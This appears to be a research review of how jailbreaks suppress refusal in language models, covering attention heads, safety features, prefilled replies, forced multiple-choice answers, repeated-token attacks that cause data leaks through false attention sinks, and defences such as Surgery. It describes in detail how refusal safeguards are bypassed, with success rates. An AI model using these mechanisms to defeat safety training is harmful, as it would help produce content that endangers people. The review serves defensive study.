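Ben-Tov and colleagues built a defence that partly idles heads, and its success makes it less likely that this attack works by idling them. They took the 1% of links from the user's text to the template tokens that had the most attention, and cut what those links carry to a tenth. Attack success fell from 60% to 9% in Gemma 2, 16% in Qwen2.5 and 24% in Llama 3.1, while scores on a general knowledge test fell by at most one point. The defence doesn't give the removed attention to other tokens, so its direct effect is the same as moving nine tenths of the attention on those links to a sink whose value is zero.

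### Heads and features that an attack suppresses

Other work has found that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, so an attack could weaken one and spare the other. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) looked for this in individual attention heads of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. From about 10,000 attacks, they kept only those where the model refused the plain request but complied with the attack. This left 378 pairs of plain requests and attacks for Llama 2 and 176 for Llama 3. They scored each head by how much its output at the end of the prompt adds to the refusal direction.

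About 20 attention heads in each model supported refusal on plain harmful requests but supported it much less under attack. More than 60% of them were in the first four layers. Another 17 to 19 heads, mostly in layers 5 to 12, responded more strongly under attack than without it.

To see whether the suppressed heads matter, Yin and colleagues pushed their outputs away from refusal on plain harmful requests, which both models normally refuse:

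| Heads changed | Llama 3 8B complies | Llama 2 7B complies |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0% | about 0% |
| 8 suppressed heads | 95.0% | 81.6% |
| All suppressed heads | 99.5% | 83.7% |
| As many random heads | 4.0% | 10.2% |

Suppressing these heads is enough to remove most refusals, though real attacks may also work in other ways. The experiment doesn't show that making the heads idle would be enough, because it subtracted a refusal component instead of setting the heads' outputs to zero. The subtraction may have made the heads reduce refusal, whereas idle heads would have added nothing.

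In the analysis by token, the request's own words contributed about equally to the scores of both groups of heads. The attack text lowered the first group's scores by about 1.5 standard deviations and raised the second group's by about as much. This suggests that the suppressed heads copy something from the attack text that counts against refusal. But the same doubt applies here, because the scores are relative to each head's average on harmless prompts, and a head that copied nothing could also score below zero.

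Yin and colleagues conclude that attacks bypass the model's representation of harm without erasing it. Their figures show that attacks do weaken the signal. The average size of the middle-layer signals fell to 56% of normal in Llama 2 and 72% in Llama 3, although this average ignores whether a signal points towards refusal or away from it. Their detector is better evidence for their conclusion. It uses internal signals that distinguish harmful from harmless prompts, without further training the model. On one benchmark of attacks, it scored 0.976 out of 1 with a small Gemma model, whose own refusals scored 0.270.

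Features in the feed-forward blocks can be suppressed too. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (Swain and Dutta, 2026) distinguishes two reasons a feature may be inactive. Either nothing in the prompt drives it, or the prompt drives it but other active features suppress it. Swain and Dutta picked 50 candidate safety features in each of five Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Zeroing a single feature turned up to 82.5% of the tested refusals into compliance.

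They then rewrote refused requests into successful jailbreaks that asked for the same thing. Inhibition of their highest-ranked features rose two- to fourfold, and those features' activity fell by up to 80%. They also amplified the inhibiting features without changing the prompt. The safety feature's activity fell and the model complied more often with related requests, while amplifying random features had no such effect. Of the studies here, this one comes closest to showing that a jailbreak can keep part of the refusal mechanism switched off, but it examined features and didn't test whether any attention head was idle.

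### Spreading refusal over more heads

If refusal depends on a few heads, an attack only has to disable those. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ranked heads in four models by the size of their output along the refusal direction and removed the highest-ranked ones. Harmful replies became much more common. With 50 of its 1,024 heads removed, Llama 3 complied with a request it had refused. But with 200 heads removed from the original Qwen model, 46% of its replies were versions of "I'm not sure what you mean", which Huang and colleagues interpret as confusion rather than recovered safety.

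The important heads that Huang and colleagues found in Llama 2 are mostly in the middle and upper layers, while Yin and colleagues found the suppressed heads mainly in the earliest layers. But Huang and colleagues measured what a head writes along the refusal direction itself, while Yin and colleagues traced that direction back through earlier layers and didn't examine the upper half of the network.

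To spread refusal across more attention heads, Huang and colleagues trained each model on its own responses to 256 harmful instructions while switching off a random half of the heads at each step. They also trained on harmless instructions with every head on. The table gives the share of harmful replies under three attacks, before and after training.

| Model | Evolved prompts | Optimised added text | Adaptive attack |
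|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 71% → 0% | 80% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 100% → 1% | 74% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Qwen 7B | 100% → 2% | 81% → 0% | 100% → 2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100% → 21% | 75% → 8% | 100% → 4% |

Removing heads also did less damage than before, so the training spread refusal across more heads. Refusal of harmless prompts that look harmful changed by less than 2.5 points. But the table compares the trained models with the originals, which had no extra refusal training, so some of the improvement could come from that training itself and not from turning heads off during it. Training the same models on the same data with all heads on would separate the two effects.

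### A harm signal that loses

Some attacks don't change how the model processes the prompt. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) studied an attack that supplies the beginning of a compliant reply and lets the model continue. The attack reduced Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 100% to 3%. The model processes the prompt before the supplied words, so any information about harm it has computed by the end of the prompt must be the same with and without the attack.

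The harm signal still has some influence, although the supplied opening outweighs it. Kwon weakened the attack so that the model refused 41 requests and complied with 29, then compared pairs containing one request of each kind. A classifier reading harm from the prompt gave the refused request the higher score in 63% to 72% of these pairs, depending on the layer.

Kwon also tried to bring refusal back. Adding a harm direction over the first half of the reply raised refusal to 42%, as much as adding it throughout. Adding it over the second half at double strength raised refusal to only 6%. Replacing the model's whole state at the start of the reply restored refusal every time, even when the new state came from harmless prompts, so the replacement had merely disrupted the continuation.

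Blocking attention from the early part of the reply to the supplied words raised the refusal rate by 21 percentage points. In a base model, which has no trained refusal to suppress, the same block cut harmful continuations from 64% to 25%, while blocking an equal amount of attention elsewhere left them at 64%. Kwon concludes that the attack works mainly because language models continue the text they are given. The same tendency could explain why Haiku finished its sentence before refusing.

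### When the reply has to be a single letter

An ordinary test format can also lower refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) compares multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a set of 3,668 about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, with open-ended versions that leave out the options. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B refused some of the open-ended questions, Llama often repeatedly, but almost never refused the multiple-choice versions. They chose the correct letter about as often on questions they had refused in open-ended form as on the others.

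The instruction to reply with only a letter causes most of this. On questions that Llama usually refused in open-ended form, the probability that it would open with a refusal was about 0.5 when the prompt showed the answer options without that instruction. Adding the instruction cut the probability to about 0.05.

The multiple-choice format also weakens the refusal signal inside Llama, in addition to leaving the model no room to express a refusal. At layer 11, the cosine similarity with the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12 for the open-ended versions and under 0.04 for the multiple-choice ones, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. The result for Qwen3 was much weaker and based on few refused questions.

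Epifantsev and colleagues argue that choosing a letter suppresses refusal. When they removed the ten attention heads that contribute most to the answer letters in Llama, the probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of opening with a refusal rose from under 0.01 to 0.05. Removing random heads changed little. Refusal didn't return in Qwen3.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. Removing heads that promote letters lowers the letters' logits, and softmax then gives every other token a larger share of the probability. A drop of about 2 in those logits could produce both changes even if the refusal signal stayed the same. The refusal signal is also already weak at layer 11, before the letter emerges at layers 15 to 18 and before the removed heads in layers 24 to 31. The instruction itself may therefore weaken refusal before the model picks a letter.

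A multiple-choice score mostly measures what a model knows. It is poor evidence about whether the model would refuse the same question from a user, so safety testers need open-ended questions too. A low score doesn't always mean the model lacks the knowledge. Claude 3.5 Haiku often chose the wrong option when users said they had a harmful purpose.

### Whether sinks play a part

None of these studies measured jailbreak success after changing an attention sink or reactivating idle heads. Huang and colleagues switched off heads that had been supporting refusal, which is the reverse of reactivating idle ones. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) examines reasoning models in which the refusal signal drops sharply at a late point. It measures attack success after removing heads that suppress refusal, but those heads were already active. *Surgery* (2026) uses sink behaviour for safety, but to defend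 against harmful fine-tuning rather than jailbreaks.

A head that attends to an empty token may still support refusal. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) studied models whose reasoning section can be left blank, and found heads that attend strongly to the blank section when a request is harmful. Removing those heads weakened the refusal signal more than removing random heads did. It is unknown whether the blank section's tokens are attention sinks in the usual sense.

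The missing experiment could start with the heads that Yin and colleagues found suppressed, measuring how much attention they give the first token with and without an attack. If that share rises under attack, researchers could lower the first token's score in those heads alone, back to its level on the plain request, and count how many attacks still succeed. They would also need to test random heads and harmless prompts as controls, because disturbing a sink can damage a model in ways unrelated to refusal.

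## Attention sinks in safety failures and defences

Researchers have edited sinks directly while studying a safety problem other than jailbreaks. When a prompt repeats one word many times, a language model can stop repeating the word and produce unrelated text. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues used such prompts to make ChatGPT stop following its instructions and output memorised training text. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traced this failure to the mechanism that creates attention sinks.

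### How a repeated word passes for the first token

Llama 2 has no signal for a token's absolute position, so it has to identify the first token indirectly. Heads in its first layer tend to attend to tokens other than the current one, but the first token can attend only to itself. This gives it a vector so distinctive that a single inner unit of the next feed-forward block separates first tokens from later ones perfectly. In the second layer, a few units that Yona and colleagues call sink neurons respond to this difference and add the massive activations.

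Ranking units by how much each adds to the start token's vector gave candidates for the sink neurons. Setting the top candidates to zero shrank the very long vectors of both the start token and the repeated words, so the same units amplify both.

Repeated words trigger these units because the first layer distinguishes a first token by its lack of different tokens to attend to, not by its position. The position code in these models changes only queries and keys, so copies of a word have identical values. Averaging identical values gives that same value, whatever the attention weights. A copy that can attend only to other copies therefore looks like a word on its own in the first layer's output.

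A real prompt also has a start token and an instruction before the copies. Yona and colleagues prove that their influence fades as the number of copies grows. If $k$ tokens come before $n$ copies, the difference between the last copy and a single word on its own, after the first attention block, is at most

$$\frac{2\,k\,r\,e^{\delta}}{n}$$

where $r$ is the length of the longest value vector and $\delta$ limits how far attention scores can differ. Ten times as many copies cut this limit to a tenth. As an illustration, suppose five tokens come before the copies and a head scores each of them 3 points higher than a copy. Each then gets about 20 times as much attention as a copy. With 100 copies, the five tokens still get half of the attention, but with 1,000 copies they get only 9%.

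This fits the large number of repeats it takes for false sinks to form: about 450 in the first Llama 7B, 1,000 in Llama 2 7B, 1,200 in Mistral 7B and 4,000 in Llama 3 8B. The effect also depends on which word is repeated. In Llama 2, repeating "Another", "bit" or "dust" created no sinks, and Yona and colleagues don't know why.

### Making a sink by isolating a token

Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, tested the first step on ordinary text, without repetition. They forced the 16th token to attend only to itself in every layer and counted the heads that gave that token more than 30% of their attention.

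| Model | Heads with a sink on the 16th token, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.7% | 84.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.0% | 50.9% |
| Pythia 1B | 0.0% | 47.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 3.7% | 15.1% |

Isolating the token in only the first three layers produced at least 90% of this effect, while isolating it in middle or late layers produced almost none. In Llama 2, isolating it in the first layer alone did very little, so the mark from the first layer may not be enough by itself. The second layer's attention block comes before the sink neurons and could blur the mark by mixing in other tokens. A long run of copies keeps the mark through both layers because there are few other tokens to mix in.

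The weak result for Mistral suggests that its sink depends more on the special start token. When Kiya and colleagues moved that token to 16th place, 64% of Mistral's heads had a sink there and only 17% had one on the new first token. Yona and colleagues found that another version of Mistral can still form false sinks when a word repeats often enough.

### From false sinks to broken output

Yona and colleagues attribute the broken output to the unusually high attention that the copies receive. What heads read from the copies probably matters as much. *Attention Needs to Focus* reports that in Qwen3-4B and BLOOM, every position in a repeated text behaves like a sink. In one comparison, the value vector of the fourth token had a length of 6.9 when the token was a comma in ordinary text and 0.13 when it was a repeated word. If the copies have value vectors near zero, the heads that should carry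 the word forward have almost nothing to copy. They would be idle, like heads attending to an ordinary sink, even though the task needs them.

This may also be why the new text is so unrelated to the prompt. Nasr and colleagues had found that the vectors of repeated tokens move towards the start token's vector. A model in that state would have little information about the earlier text, and might continue as if a new document were beginning. This explanation is a guess, and Yona and colleagues say they can't explain how false sinks would lead to leaks of training data.

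The evidence for a leak is also weak. When prompted with the word "as" repeated 50 times, Pythia 12B wrote a short passage about 3D printing that resembles text from a website in its training data. But the passage is a paraphrase and its topic is common, so it need not come from that website. Fifty repeats are far fewer than the other models needed to form false sinks, and the paper identifies no sink neurons in Pythia.

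Repeated words can cause errors without any sink failure. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked five models how often "apple" appears in a list of ten apples. Llama 3.2 1B answered 8 and Llama 3.2 3B answered 14. A simple classifier could read the correct count from the models' activations, but a late feed-forward block replaced it with a fixed wrong answer. Removing that block changed the answer.

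Venkatesh rules out attention sinks as the cause of the error because the models spread attention about as evenly over a list of ten apples as over a list of nine apples and a banana. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models also failed on the list with the banana. Tracing the error to a specific block is better evidence. Ten copies are also probably too few to create false sinks.

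### Correcting the sink without removing it

Sun, Chen and colleagues showed that zeroing the massive activations in Llama 2 destroys its predictions, so a correction has to preserve them at the first token, which is the real sink. Yona and colleagues record a sink neuron's activity at the second token of the prompt, where it is normally low, and use that value at every later token. The first token keeps its massive activations, but copies of a repeated token later in the prompt can't acquire them from this neuron.

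The table shows how the correction changed scores on five unrelated tests, in percentage points:

| Test | Llama 7B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | +0.12 | +0.97 | −0.83 |
| Sentence completion (HellaSwag) | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.48 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −1.83 | +0.24 | −1.11 |
| Resolving pronouns (WinoGrande) | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.48 |
| School science (ARC) | +0.26 | −0.18 | −0.51 |

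Yona and colleagues call these changes negligible. That seems fair for Llama 2, but Mistral scored slightly lower on every test, which suggests that the correction does make it a little worse. Llama 2 also normally forms a sink at the first full stop or line break. If the same neuron creates that sink, the correction removes it too, and the sink is apparently unnecessary for these tests.

Yona and colleagues give only a few examples of the correction restoring normal repetition, so its success rate is unknown. It should still be harder to get around than a filter for repeated words. In Llama 2's first layer, different heads do the marking for different groups of tokens, and mixing tokens from a single group can create false sinks without any repetition. A filter would miss a prompt like this, but the correction acts on the neuron that prompts with and without repetition both activate. They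 didn't measure how often the attack succeeds without repetition.

### Sink divergence and the Surgery defence

Sinks can also help a hidden trigger restore knowledge that a model had been trained to forget, as Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Forgetting to Forget*.

*Surgery* proposes a defence against harmful fine-tuning. Some companies let customers train a model further on their own examples, and a few harmful examples can undo the model's refusals. The defence assumes that the company has two sets of texts of its own, one that pairs harmful requests with harmful answers and one that pairs them with refusals.

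For each head $h$, the paper measures the average attention that other tokens give to the sink, which it defines as the token that gets the most attention across all heads. A head's sink divergence is the difference between the two sets:

$$d_h = \alpha_h(\text{harmful answers}) - \alpha_h(\text{refusals})$$

A head that gives the sink 60% of its attention on harmful answers and 50% on refusals has a sink divergence of 0.1. In Llama 3 8B, about half of the heads have a positive value and half a negative one. The paper proposes that the heads with positive values are the ones that learn harmful behaviour, and adds a penalty for them during fine-tuning:

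$$\min_w \; f(w) + \frac{\lambda}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{h\in\mathcal{H}} \max(0,\, d_h)$$

Here $f(w)$ is the ordinary loss on the customer's data, $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of all heads, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Heads with a negative value add nothing to the penalty. With the usual setting of $\lambda = 300$, an average excess of one percentage point adds 3 to the loss, which strongly pushes training towards removing it. After training, more than 96% of heads had a negative value.

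Surgery's penalty doesn't require the model to stop forming sinks, although Su and colleagues list Surgery among methods that prevent them. A head could give the sink 90% of its attention on both sets of texts and add nothing to the loss.

### How much Surgery helps

The main experiment fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 900 school mathematics problems and 100 harmful examples. The table gives the share of unsafe replies to new harmful requests, as judged by a moderation classifier.

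| Test | No defence | Best of six earlier defences | Surgery | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 27.60% | 14.80% (Lisa) | 8.90% | 5.90 |
| HarmBench | 28.75% | 20.75% (Lisa) | 9.50% | 11.25 |
| SorryBench | 30.91% | 22.50% (AsFT) | 12.95% | 9.55 |

Lisa alternates between safety examples and the customer's data, while AsFT penalises weight changes that move the model away from its safety-trained behaviour. The harmful training examples came from BeaverTails, so the other two tests are better evidence of whether the defence generalises. Accuracy on the mathematics problems was 68.5% with Surgery, 69.5% with Lisa and 64.7% without a defence. Surgery added about three minutes to an 11-minute training run.

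The advantage was smaller in Gemma 2 9B. Surgery cut unsafe replies to 8.2%, compared with 9.5% for SafeGrad, the best earlier defence, but mathematics accuracy was 77.1% instead of 80.4%. Surgery also depends on the learning rate. In Llama 3, a rate ten times higher led to 23.3% unsafe replies and 6.2% accuracy. Most of the other defences also failed at that rate, but AsFT kept 71.7% accuracy with 19.3% unsafe replies.

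Even when the customer's data contained nothing harmful, Surgery reduced unsafe replies to 5.5%, compared with 15.1% without a defence. Some of its benefit must therefore come from something other than blocking harmful examples, perhaps from the company's own harmful answers and refusals, which the penalty uses at every step.

### Whether sink attention causes the harm

The paper gives two reasons to think that heads with positive sink divergence cause harmful behaviour. One is that these heads become more common when the training data is more harmful. In models defended with Lisa, their number rose from 553 to 580 as the share of harmful examples went from zero to half. That increase of 27 out of 1,024 heads seems too small to explain much.

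The second reason is an experiment that switched heads off, though the paper reports its result inconsistently. According to the figure's caption, disabling heads with positive values makes the model less harmful, and the paper's hypothesis relies on this. One sentence in the main text reports the reverse, that disabling more of these heads makes the model more harmful and disabling heads with negative values makes it less harmful. That sentence is probably a slip, because the next one again attributes the harm to the heads with positive values.

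But the reverse result would be easier to explain if sinks keep heads idle. A head with positive sink divergence gives the sink more attention on harmful answers than on refusals, so it should add less to harmful answers. Switching it off should then mostly weaken refusals. On this view, the published hypothesis attributes harmful answers to heads that contribute relatively little to them. The hypothesis could still be right, because Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that attention to a sink is an unreliable measure of what a head adds. Sink divergence also doesn't correct for length. Harmful answers may be longer than refusals, and a sink's share of attention tends to fall as a text gets longer.

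An experiment in *Surgery* casts further doubt on whether sinks are essential. It replaced sink attention in the penalty with the length of each head's output, again comparing harmful answers with refusals. At its best setting, the new penalty cut unsafe replies in Llama 3 to 9.4%, close to Surgery's 8.9%. In Gemma 2, the rate was 11.6%, compared with Surgery's 8.2%, but mathematics accuracy was higher.

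The two measures put 508 heads, about half of those in Llama 3, in opposite groups. Each measure splits the heads roughly evenly, so chance would produce about as much disagreement. If only one particular group of heads learned harmful behaviour, a penalty aimed at a nearly unrelated group should have worked much worse than it did.

When researchers changed the units that create sinks, the false sinks that appear with repeated words disappeared, so the sink mechanism causes them. In Surgery, sink attention may only mark which heads matter, or it may be one of many internal differences between harmful answers and refusals that a penalty could use. The penalty can change any weight in the model, so something other than the change in sink attention may have reduced unsafe replies.

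A control experiment could reverse only that change. Researchers would take a model trained with Surgery and add a constant to each head's score for the sink token, chosen so that the head's sink attention returns to its level in a model fine-tuned without the defence. This would leave the weights unchanged, and each head would still divide its remaining attention among the other tokens in the same proportions. Sink attention would be part of the cause if unsafe replies rose from 9% back towards 28%, and only a marker if they stayed near 9%. The researchers would also need to apply the same constants to randomly chosen heads and check that mathematics accuracy did not fall.
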